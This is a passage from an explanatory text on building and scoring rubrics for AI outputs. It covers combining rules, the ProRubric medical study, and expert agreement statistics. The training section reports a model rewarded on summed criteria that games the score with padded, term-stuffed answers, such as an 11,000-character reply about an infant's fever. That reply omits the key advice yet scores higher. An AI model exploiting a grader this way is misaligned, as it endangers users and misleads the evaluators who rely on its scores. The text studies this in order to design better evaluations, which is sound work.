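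The evaluator also writes a memo that satisfies every item and gives it to the second partner with only the client's request. The partner points out that clause 20 requires notice by post, so a client who followed the memo and sent an email would still be bound by the contract. The evaluator then adds item 8: "The memo tells the company to send the notice by post."

The rubric still has no item for tone, which the original item 1 covered badly. The partners could not agree on a new item that two other lawyers would score the same way, so they leave tone to a comment box. If the firm later has a model write rubrics for other contracts, the evaluator can test those rubrics by editing a few memos to satisfy them, then scoring the edited memos on rubrics the partners have written for the same requests.

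## Combining criteria into one score

The repaired rubric for the client memo has seven items that earn points and one that deducts them. If the seven have equal weight, a memo that omits the instruction to send the notice by post scores six out of seven, or 86%. A client who relied on this memo could still be bound by the contract. The judge has marked every item correctly, so only a different rule for combining the marks would lower the score.

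### Four rules applied to one example

The usual rule is the weighted sum. Leaving penalties aside, it is

$$\text{sum} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. Each criterion earns the same points whatever happens to the others, which is what makes compensation possible. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

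A gate fails the whole output when it misses an essential criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, multiplies the weighted sum by a factor *G*:

$$\text{gated score} = G \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*G* is 1 if the output meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any.

Grouping applies the same strictness to parts of the rubric. In the version used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a group of criteria earns its combined weight only if the output meets all of them:

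$$\text{grouped score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in k} w_i$$

The product is 1 when every criterion in group *k* is met and 0 when any is missed.

To reach an overall verdict, a judge considers the output against the whole checklist and gives it a single score, for example from 1 to 10. The judge decides case by case, without a formula, how much each missed criterion matters.

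Suppose a rubric for medical answers has ten equally weighted criteria. Five concern the urgent decision, such as whether the patient should go to hospital now, three concern the examination to expect there, and two concern self-care. Answer A misses only one urgent criterion, and answer B misses only the two self-care criteria. The table includes two more answers for comparison. To pass the gate, an answer must meet all five urgent criteria.

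| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses one urgent criterion | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: misses both self-care criteria | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: misses one self-care criterion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D: misses all five urgent criteria | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The sum ranks A above B, although A got part of the urgent decision wrong. The gate and the groups both rank B above A. However, they also give A the same score as D, which got nothing about the urgent decision right, and the groups give B and C the same score.

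Grouping puts B ahead partly because the urgent group happens to have the most criteria. If the urgent group had two criteria and the self-care group had five, A would score 0.8 and B 0.5. Points from one group can still make up for failure in another, so group weights need as much thought as individual weights.

### Why heavier weights only partly help

One remedy is to give the decisive criterion more weight. If the urgent criterion that A misses counts three times as much as any other, A scores 9 out of 12 (75%) and B scores 10 out of 12 (83%). This ranks B above A, but 75% still looks respectable for an answer that may send a patient home with an emergency. If someone later adds ten easy criteria that both answers meet, A's score rises to 86%.

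A criterion's weight may also differ from its influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied AI judges that return graded marks reflecting their confidence. Suppose such a judge marks memos on whether they state the notice period, averaging 0.9 for those that do and 0.1 for those that don't. On "explains the commercial risk", its averages are only 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, the notice period has four times the influence on the total, because the gap between its averages is 0.8 rather than 0.2. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to even out such gaps, but on one dataset this lowered the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in the marks.

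The exact weighting may matter little when choosing between two finished outputs. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the judges' marks fixed and compared several ways of weighting and averaging them. A simple weighted sum picked the better of two responses about 73% of the time, and the alternatives changed that by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points. All the methods were averages of some kind, so the result doesn't extend to gates or groups. It also doesn't extend to a model that learns from the scores and can change its answers to suit the rule.

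### Training a model on summed criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what happens in that situation by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, an AI judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The study then used HealthBench to measure the results in two ways. Coverage was the score on the benchmark's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training rewarded. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use. These criteria measure whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

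| Rule used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, criteria unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Overall verdict with the checklist in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points, which would have looked like an improvement on its own, but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the resulting model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

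Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the rule for combining them must have caused part of the loss. The other two alternatives did slightly better on average, but appropriateness ranged from 31.9 to 38.8 across the three training runs that grouped the criteria without rewording them, which is too wide a spread to rank the alternatives. The pattern was similar in a model twice the size.

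### How ProRubric groups the criteria

The version with failure clauses is the study's own method, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist's criteria into two to five groups, usually following the stages of a consultation, and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which states what makes an answer fail that group regardless of what else it contains. For example, a failure clause can forbid a risky and unnecessary test even if no criterion in the original checklist does. The judge then gives one yes or no per group.

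For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

- recognising the emergency (weight 59)
- explaining the possible causes (118)
- describing the expected examinations and scans (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

An answer that failed the emergency group but satisfied the other three would still score 174 out of 233, or 75%. This is the same problem as in the ten-criterion example, but with groups instead of single criteria. The study acknowledges that a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another.

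### Testing other explanations

The model trained on the sum gave answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length seemed a likely cause of its low appropriateness score. Halving the length limit during training made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing points for formatting and duplicates resulted in a score of 25.3.

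The scores in the table came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different AI judge from the one used in training. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third company, gave lower scores overall but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.84). Scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge showed a much smaller loss of appropriateness, 8.2 points instead of 28.1. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared medical answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model over the one trained on the sum in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs they could decide.

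The study also trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, which the collection's creators had selected by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the questions and criteria were not themselves harmful. Imitation achieved about the same coverage as ProRubric and far higher appropriateness, but it lowered the model's score on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left that score unchanged.

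### Editing answers before any training

An evaluator can look for the same weakness without training a model. The study took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the score changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, criteria unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
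| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer gains more by mentioning a term than it loses by dropping its most important recommendation. Dropping the recommendation lowers the score by 0.9 points, which is no more than a harmless paraphrase changes it. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for adding terms and barely penalizes it for leaving out the main advice.

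ProRubric heavily penalizes the needless test, but it is weaker on the most important edit, deleting the key advice. That deletion lowers the score by 2.2 points, exactly what naming an item adds, so an answer could make both changes and keep the same score. The law firm could test its memo rubric the same way in an afternoon. If deleting the recommendation barely lowers the score, the firm should change the rule or the weights before using the scores.

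### Limits of the ProRubric study

An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored appropriateness in place of a clinician. On answers that physicians had already marked, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.

ProRubric's 36.8 is also well below the untrained model's 54.1. According to the study, this is because extra material still earns points across groups, and the answers were indeed still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The untrained model's figure is high partly because its cautious answers leave out much of what the checklists require. Judges without a rubric disagreed about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with ProRubric in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in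 80%.

Outside medicine, summing criteria was not always harmful. In writing, judges shown no rubric preferred the model trained on summed criteria almost without exception. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so in only 55% of decided pairs. In science, the judges flatly disagreed with one another.

The rule was only part of the cause of the damage in medicine. The researchers added one criterion to every summed checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The gain is unsurprising because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, but it supports the view of Mahmoud and colleagues that omissions in rubrics cause this kind of failure. The two explanations are compatible, and adding the criterion to ProRubric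 raised its appropriateness further, to 43.1.

### What strict rules cost

An all-or-nothing score hides differences between imperfect outputs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% with partial credit but earned full marks in only 26.6% of its attempts. Four weaker models averaged between 32% and 40% with partial credit. Counting only perfect attempts would put all four between 1% and 4% and hide the fact that one of them is clearly ahead.

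Strict scoring can also leave a model in training with nothing to learn from, because all its answers to a question may get the same score. This happened about two thirds of the time when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group and scored eight answers per question.

The cost grows with the number of criteria. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, gave coding agents tasks with constraints on how to do the work, such as which files to change and which tests to run. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied every item on only 19.0% of tasks. Five engineers audited a sample of the constraints and judged 94% of them feasible, which sounds reassuring. But the tasks have about eight constraints each. If infeasible constraints occur independently at that rate, the share of tasks with at least one is

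$$1 - 0.94^8 \approx 39\%.$$

Under a weighted sum, an impossible constraint costs an output a few points. Under an all-or-nothing rule, no output can pass that task.

Judging errors add up in the same way. If a judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a flawless output passes five essential criteria only 77% of the time.

In ProRubric's car accident example, one questionable requirement can heavily penalize a good answer. An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't send the patient for urgent evaluation or if it omits the advice not to eat or drink beforehand. An answer that says "go to the emergency department immediately" without mentioning food therefore loses all 59 points, the same as one that tells the patient to rest at home. The advice about food is sound, since the patient may need surgery, but few doctors would consider the two answers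 equally bad. The judge's single verdict on the group also doesn't show which requirement the answer missed.

In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) defends strict scoring for professional work. Each of the benchmark's 223 tasks has five mandatory criteria based on mistakes that an experienced practitioner would correct, and an output that misses any of the five scores zero. In one task, a manager asks for an improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. A plan with subjective goals could become evidence against the company in court, however well the rest is written. The best model passed all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, and outputs that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria.

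A weighted sum would have given those outputs a good deal of credit. It is unknown whether practitioners would have rejected all of them. The practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, but a single AI judge marked the outputs, and Maloo selected the final criteria from drafts written by language models.

### Softer versions of a gate

Several benchmarks limit how much one failed criterion can lower the score. Vrdoljak and colleagues zero the score only for violations that a software maintainer would never accept, such as tampering with the project's own tests. Missing an essential property caps the score instead, for example at 0.60. Caps lowered the score in 7.8% of attempts, and violations zeroed it in 2.3%. Removing both rules would have added up to 3.7 points to a model's average without changing the ranking. In the medical example, a cap of 0.60 on the urgent criteria would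 give answer A a score of 0.6, below B's 0.8 but above D's 0.5, which is arguably the right order.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows an output to meet one essential criterion only partly, but zeroes the score if it partly meets two or fails one outright. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, rejects a plain gate because it would give zero to an agent that drew the requested shape but put it in the wrong place. Its formula gives credit for such progress.

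When the judge could give each ProRubric group one of four levels instead of a yes or no, appropriateness was 36.3, practically the same as before. The benefit evidently came from judging related criteria together and did not depend on failing a group for one missing item.

### Choosing a rule

A weighted sum fits work in which each item is useful by itself. For example, a survey of research methods that covers nine of ten methods is nearly as good as one that covers all ten. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards this kind of breadth, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). A sum is also the best choice for tracking gradual progress.

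A gate is appropriate when a failure makes the output unusable regardless of what else it contains, and the judge can detect that failure reliably. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a gate for instructions to a milling machine. If the simulated tool collides with something, the score is zero, however closely the finished part resembles the design. For other tasks, the benchmark uses weighted sums and simple checklist averages. An invented court case would justify a gate at the law firm, because a partner would reject the memo for that alone and anyone can look the case up. "The advice is clear" would be a poor gate, since two careful judges may disagree about it.

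Groups suit instructions that work only when complete. The client in the supply contract must give 90 days' notice, in writing and by post, and a memo that omits any of these requirements leaves the client bound. The three requirements therefore belong in one group, while the accounts of the two court decisions can earn points separately. A group may be too crude when one criterion matters only if another is met. For example, explaining how to send the notice is of little use in a memo that wrongly advises against terminating. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles such cases by recording how the criteria depend on one another, which takes extra work for every rubric.

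An overall verdict, given with the checklist in view, is best when a criterion's importance varies from case to case. A self-care tip is trivial for a patient on the way to hospital but may be the main point of a reply to someone with a cold, and no fixed weight suits both. However, a reader can't recalculate the score or see how much each failure lowered it, so the evaluator should keep the mark for each criterion next to the verdict.

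The firm can test the sum, the gate and the groups on memos that partners have already accepted or refused. If the judge has marked every criterion separately, the firm can compare these rules by recalculating scores from the same marks, but to test an overall verdict, the judge would have to read the memos again. The best rule is the one that most often scores accepted memos above refused ones. The firm should then check that rule on memos it did not use to choose it.

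## How experts apply a rubric and how far they agree

Every rule for combining criteria depends on the marks given for each criterion, and two experts using the same rubric can mark the same memo differently. Some differences come from haste or vague wording, which an evaluator can reduce. Others come from different ideas of what good work is, and more training or more raters won't remove them.

At the law firm, a partner who applies the repaired rubric reads the client's request and the contract, then the whole memo, and only then the criteria. For each criterion, she finds the passage that decides it, marks the criterion as met or not met, and writes a line explaining why. The written reasons take time, but they let somebody else check her marks and help the evaluator tell whether a partner overlooked clause 20 or interpreted it differently. In *MKA*, a benchmark of professional tasks for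 AI agents (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), experts worked in much this way and wrote a rationale for every pass or fail.

### One impression behind many marks

A partner who likes the opening of a memo may mark its legal analysis generously. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences marks that are supposed to be separate. It is hard to prove from the marks alone because good qualities often occur together. A lawyer who organises a memo well probably also reads contracts carefully.

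Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, avoided this problem by having some groups of raters score a single quality of student essays while another group scored several. They found signs of a halo effect when the same rater gave all the scores. The firm could likewise have one partner mark the legal criteria and another the practical advice. A simpler precaution is to mark one criterion across all the memos before starting the next.

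Similar evidence comes from mental-health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated AI-written answers on eight dimensions, including the severity and likelihood of any harm. The ratings for severity and likelihood correlated at 0.914, even though a severe harm can be very unlikely. Perhaps the more severe harms in these answers really were more likely.

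That can't explain another of their results. The correlation between ratings for empathy and for boundaries (how clearly an answer acknowledges the limits of an AI system) was 0.901 for one psychiatrist, 0.397 for another and 0.051 for the third. All three rated the same answers, so the variation must come from the psychiatrists.

Experts can still disagree when they compare outputs side by side. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 29 researchers choose between AI-written literature surveys, and reported separate results for outline, content and references. The researchers agreed most on outlines. Guo and colleagues suggest that experts share few standards for long-form content, and that visible features of a survey's structure partly influenced judgements of its content.

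Some markers decide on a grade before they look at the criteria. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark My Words*, asked twelve university lecturers to think aloud while grading. Most judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and the others used them mainly afterwards, to check or justify a grade. Sadler's markers did something similar when they adjusted individual marks until the total looked right.

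A partner who decides how good a memo is before marking it against the rubric may be right about the memo, but the firm can't tell from her marks what to fix. Asking her to point to a passage for each mark makes it harder for her to adjust the marks to fit her verdict without noticing.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of marks on which two raters agree. It can be high even when the raters agree about little that matters. Suppose two partners each decide which of 100 memos they would send:

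| | Partner B sends | Partner B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A sends | 90 | 4 |
| Partner A refuses | 4 | 2 |

The two partners agreed on 92 of the 100 memos. Each refused six, but only two of those were the same. Because each accepted 94% of the memos, they would agree on about 89% even if each picked memos to refuse at random (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.887).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

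$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

The firm mainly wants to know which memos to hold back, so the kappa of 0.29 is more useful to it than the 92% agreement rate. But the partners refused so few memos that a couple of different decisions could change kappa substantially. If they had agreed on four refusals instead of two, it would have been 0.65.

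Raw agreement and kappa are closer when passes and failures are more evenly mixed. In *MKA*, an AI judge and the experts agreed on 96.2% of marks. Chance would have produced 57.6% agreement, so kappa was 0.91.

Versions of kappa also define chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that people who guess would use each category equally often, so chance agreement on a yes/no question is always 50%. For the same decisions by the two partners, it gives (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. A study that reports a kappa should therefore name the version and state how common each verdict was.

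For graded marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the outputs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between outputs}}{\text{variance between outputs} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{error}}$$

Suppose one partner gives three memos 3, 4 and 5 points and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the memos in the same order, but the second partner is always two points stricter. The variance between the memos is 1 and the variance between the partners is 2, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. Some versions of the ICC leave out differences in strictness and would give 1 here. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works for any number of raters and for both categories and graded marks. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

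### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems of varying severity and collected answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on five-point scales with a written description of each level. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They did not know which model had written which answer.

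Across all eight dimensions combined, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269. This means about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the items rated, and the rest was disagreement or error. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor. The ICCs for individual dimensions ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries.

Some of the largest disagreements were about the most dangerous situations. Ratings deviated by 0.60 points on average where an answer might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points where it might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The 0.14-point difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

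When rating boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. Interviews afterward showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high ratings only to answers that reminded the user that an AI system, not a professional, had written them. The more lenient one was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

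Jafari and colleagues attribute such differences to clinical outlook. The lenient psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The strict psychiatrist stressed culture and how little an AI system knows about the user's circumstances. The third panel member cared most about whether the answer would lead a person to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again.

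This explanation fits the boundary ratings well but is less certain for the others. People can come up with tidy reasons afterward. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't distinguish a steady difference in outlook from inconsistency.

The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best rating on every dimension, but in the results, a high harm rating means more harm. The strict psychiatrist gave the highest harm ratings. If the methods section is right, that psychiatrist considered the answers safer than the other experts did, which would undermine the paper's portrayal of this psychiatrist as consistently strict.

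A vague criterion may also explain part of the disagreement over boundaries. "Reminds the user that it is an AI system" and "suggests professional help" are separate requirements, and the psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether an answer met each one, but they would still have disagreed about whether an answer needs the reminder.

### What more raters can fix

Averaging the marks of several raters cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

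$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.269, three psychiatrists give

$$\frac{3 \times 0.269}{1 + 2 \times 0.269} \approx 0.52,$$

which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for the panel's average. Reaching 0.8, a level suitable for more serious decisions, would take about eleven psychiatrists. For boundaries alone it would take 42.

A reliability of 0.8 means that a second panel of similar psychiatrists would produce similar averages, but those averages may not match any psychiatrist's judgment. If lenient psychiatrists give an answer a 4 on boundaries and an equal number of strict ones give it a 2, the average of 3 describes an answer that handles boundaries moderately well, which neither group believes. The average also depends on how many psychiatrists of each kind the evaluator recruited. If the answer needs a 3 to pass, it passes with an average of 3.3 from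 two lenient psychiatrists and one strict one, but fails with 2.7 from one lenient and two strict. A larger panel makes the average more stable but doesn't remove this dependence.

A rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 does less harm when the scores are used only to rank answers, because the low scores reduce all the averages by about the same amount and hardly change the order.

The usual alternative to averaging is to have the experts talk until they agree. Jafari and colleagues doubt this would have helped. They argue that long discussion can produce conformity, and that one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a defensible standard. A member of the panel said that there is no objective test for a good response.

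That objection applies only where no outside fact could settle the disagreement. Two partners who disagree about whether clause 20 allows notice by email, for example, can settle it by rereading the clause.

### Rubrics on which experts almost always agree

In *MKA*, AI agents work from material such as blueprints, medical scans and charts, and usually produce a finished file. Three experts independently marked one output for each of 50 tasks. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of marks, and all three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.996.

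Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity because the criteria specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules. Checking whether a workbook contains the right total, for example, leaves an expert little room for personal judgment. They had also limited the exercise to criteria with the three highest of five weights, to focus on substantive factual, quantitative and structural requirements.

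Law offers more room for dispute, but Lee, On and colleagues (2025) also obtained strong agreement in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers marked AI-written analyses of 44 court cases, and their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. The criteria came from the courts' judgments. For each issue a court had considered, the lawyers marked whether the analysis raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. Half of the score depended on whether the analysis predicted the court's final order.

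The LEGIT dataset excludes cases about matters the law leaves to the judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence within a permitted range. The lawyers therefore didn't have to decide whether a court was right, or whether they would have put the argument differently.

The engineers and lawyers had easier questions to answer than the psychiatrists, so these figures don't show that engineers and lawyers are more consistent. Agreement can vary with the question even within one panel. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge short answers with a reference answer in view. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61 when they judged whether an answer was correct, but their alpha was only 0.21 when they judged whether the question was easy, medium or hard.

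Leaving out what experts dispute can thus raise agreement on a rubric. The partners sensibly left tone out of the memo rubric, but high agreement on that rubric would not show that they agree about memos. In the *MKA* study, experts marked criteria and did not report whether they would have used the file. Three consultants could confirm every number in a slide deck and still disagree about whether to show it to a client.

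To find out how much a rubric omits, an evaluator can ask each expert for an overall verdict as well as marks on the rubric. If the experts agree on 99% of the marks but only 60% of the verdicts, the rubric omits or wrongly weights something that matters to at least some of them.

### Marking sentences or whole answers

Agreement also depends on how much text a rater judges at once. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 300 answers to real patients' questions, some by physicians and some by AI models. Six physicians each rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa.

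| Dimension | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Bologna and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about risks, because the sentence-level agreement falls to 0.27 when they combine the sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer. Risk disclosure is hard to rate because raters have to notice which risks an answer leaves out.

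The 0.90 agreement on correctness may be partly due to the choice of statistic. If nearly every sentence was correct, physicians would agree most of the time by default, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that. However, agreement was still 0.88 when one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect.

Rating six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six, with a correlation above 0.8. The firm could therefore have reviewers check each legal statement in a memo, or a sample of them if the memo is long, and give a single mark for whether the memo answers the client's question.

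### Who counts as an expert

The right rater depends on the criterion. A contract lawyer should mark whether the advice on termination is correct, but a client is a better judge of whether a non-lawyer can follow it. Specialists also have limits within their own field. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain from questions outside their expertise, and the physicians abstained more often on questions they considered hard. Without that option, some of their marks would have been guesses.

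Users can miss things that trained raters notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, prompting it to write as a friend, as a therapist or in its default style. They studied endorsement, which includes agreeing with the poster's account of events or moral judgement of other people. Endorsement can be kind, but it can also reinforce a mistaken view of a quarrel.

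Two raters from a professional counselling programme agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified 18 of them (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although AI judges found more endorsement in the friend's.

The trained raters were an imperfect standard, with a kappa for endorsement of 0.40. The study counted only the instances on which they agreed, which were presumably the clearer ones. The lay raters were reading replies to strangers, and a person in distress might react differently. The study supports using trained raters to look for a specific behaviour that readers may not notice, but not to decide what users find helpful.

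An evaluator also needs more than one expert per field to measure agreement. Guo and colleagues matched every expert to surveys from their own discipline, but biology, physics and psychology each had only one expert, so readers can't tell whether a judgment in those disciplines reflects the field's standard or one person's taste.

### Practice and hidden sources

Before the real marking starts, raters can each mark the same few memos independently and then discuss every difference. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot studies in which physicians had to explain large disagreements, and wrote a codebook of definitions and examples that the physicians could consult throughout.

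Practice of this kind corrects misunderstandings, but its effect is limited. The psychiatrists practised for 90 minutes and agreed poorly, whereas Philipp and colleagues' physicians reached moderate agreement on correctness without any practice or discussion. The tasks and statistics differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that practice can't settle a question on which experts disagree. To see whether practice worked, the evaluator should measure agreement on memos that the raters have not discussed.

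The repeated memos used to detect drifting standards also show how consistent each partner is. If a partner contradicts her own earlier marks as often as she contradicts her colleagues, differing outlooks are a poor explanation for their disagreement. Bologna and colleagues included such repeats, but six per physician and format were too few for a firm result. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code changes that their projects had already merged, so standards do seem to vary over time or between people in the same role.

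METR conceded that hiding who or what wrote an output doesn't always work. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study correctly identified the version (friend, therapist or default) 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### How many raters to use

To decide whether one memo can go out, the firm needs several marks on it or a criterion on which partners rarely differ. One mark per memo can be enough to compare two AI systems over hundreds of memos, because random errors largely cancel out. Differences in strictness cancel out only if each partner marks about as many memos from one system as from the other.

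Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate a common set of 200 questions, each with five answers, which showed how well the panel agreed. Two physicians rated each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician added a vote when those two did not produce a majority. Apart from these extra votes, the plan required 9,200 sets of ratings, compared with 38,000 if all ten had rated every question.

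An agreement figure from one AI system may not hold for the next. The psychiatrists disagreed far more about how GPT-5 handled boundaries than about how the other three models did. A firm that changes its AI system should have partners mark a common set of memos again.

### When to report disagreement

Bologna and colleagues found that only four of 14 earlier studies with expert raters reported how much the raters agreed. A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can hide a dimension on which the experts hardly agree. Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability for each dimension before deciding how to combine the ratings. They also suggest asking experts to describe their outlook before they start and sending the most disputed cases for human review.

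The written reasons help the evaluator decide how to handle each disagreement. A partner who missed a sentence can correct her mark. If two partners understood "recommends a next step" differently, the evaluator should rewrite the criterion and have them mark it again. If they read the memo and the criterion the same way but want different things, the evaluator should report both verdicts.

Suppose three of the firm's eight partners refuse any memo without a sentence telling the client to call before acting, while the other five delete that sentence as padding. The firm needs one policy, and its managing partner can choose to require the sentence. All eight will then agree close to 100% of the time on whether a memo "tells the client to call before acting." The firm's evaluation should still record that the managing partner made the rule and that five of the eight would have sent the memo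 without the sentence.

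## Choosing between rubric scores and side-by-side comparison

Two partners at a firm who can't agree on how many points a memo deserves may still agree on which of two memos is better. Comparative judgement uses such choices instead of scores. It needs no rubric, but it doesn't show the firm what was wrong with the losing memo.

### From Thurstone to essay marking

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone. Most travellers can tell which of two suitcases is heavier, but few could say that one weighs 17 kilograms.

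Essay marking has a similar problem because some teachers are stricter than others. Comparison removes differences in strictness because nobody gives a number. In a typical exercise, several teachers each choose the better essay in many pairs, and software combines their choices into a scale. Each essay is compared with several others by different teachers.

The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt argued in 2012 for marking essays by comparing them. In their study of lawyers, Yang and colleagues cite him and later authors for the finding that comparison is more reliable than rubric marking for complex work. They also cite evidence that novices can compare writing about as reliably as experienced raters. However, raters can agree closely with either method, so the essay research doesn't show that comparison is always more reliable.

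### Turning wins into a ranking

Suppose several partners compare three client memos, A, B and C, and judge each pair 15 times.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 10, B wins 5 |
| A against C | A wins 12, C wins 3 |
| B against C | B wins 10, C wins 5 |

A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8, so the order is clear. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, also estimates how far apart the memos are. It gives each memo a score *θ* and assumes that

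$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}.$$

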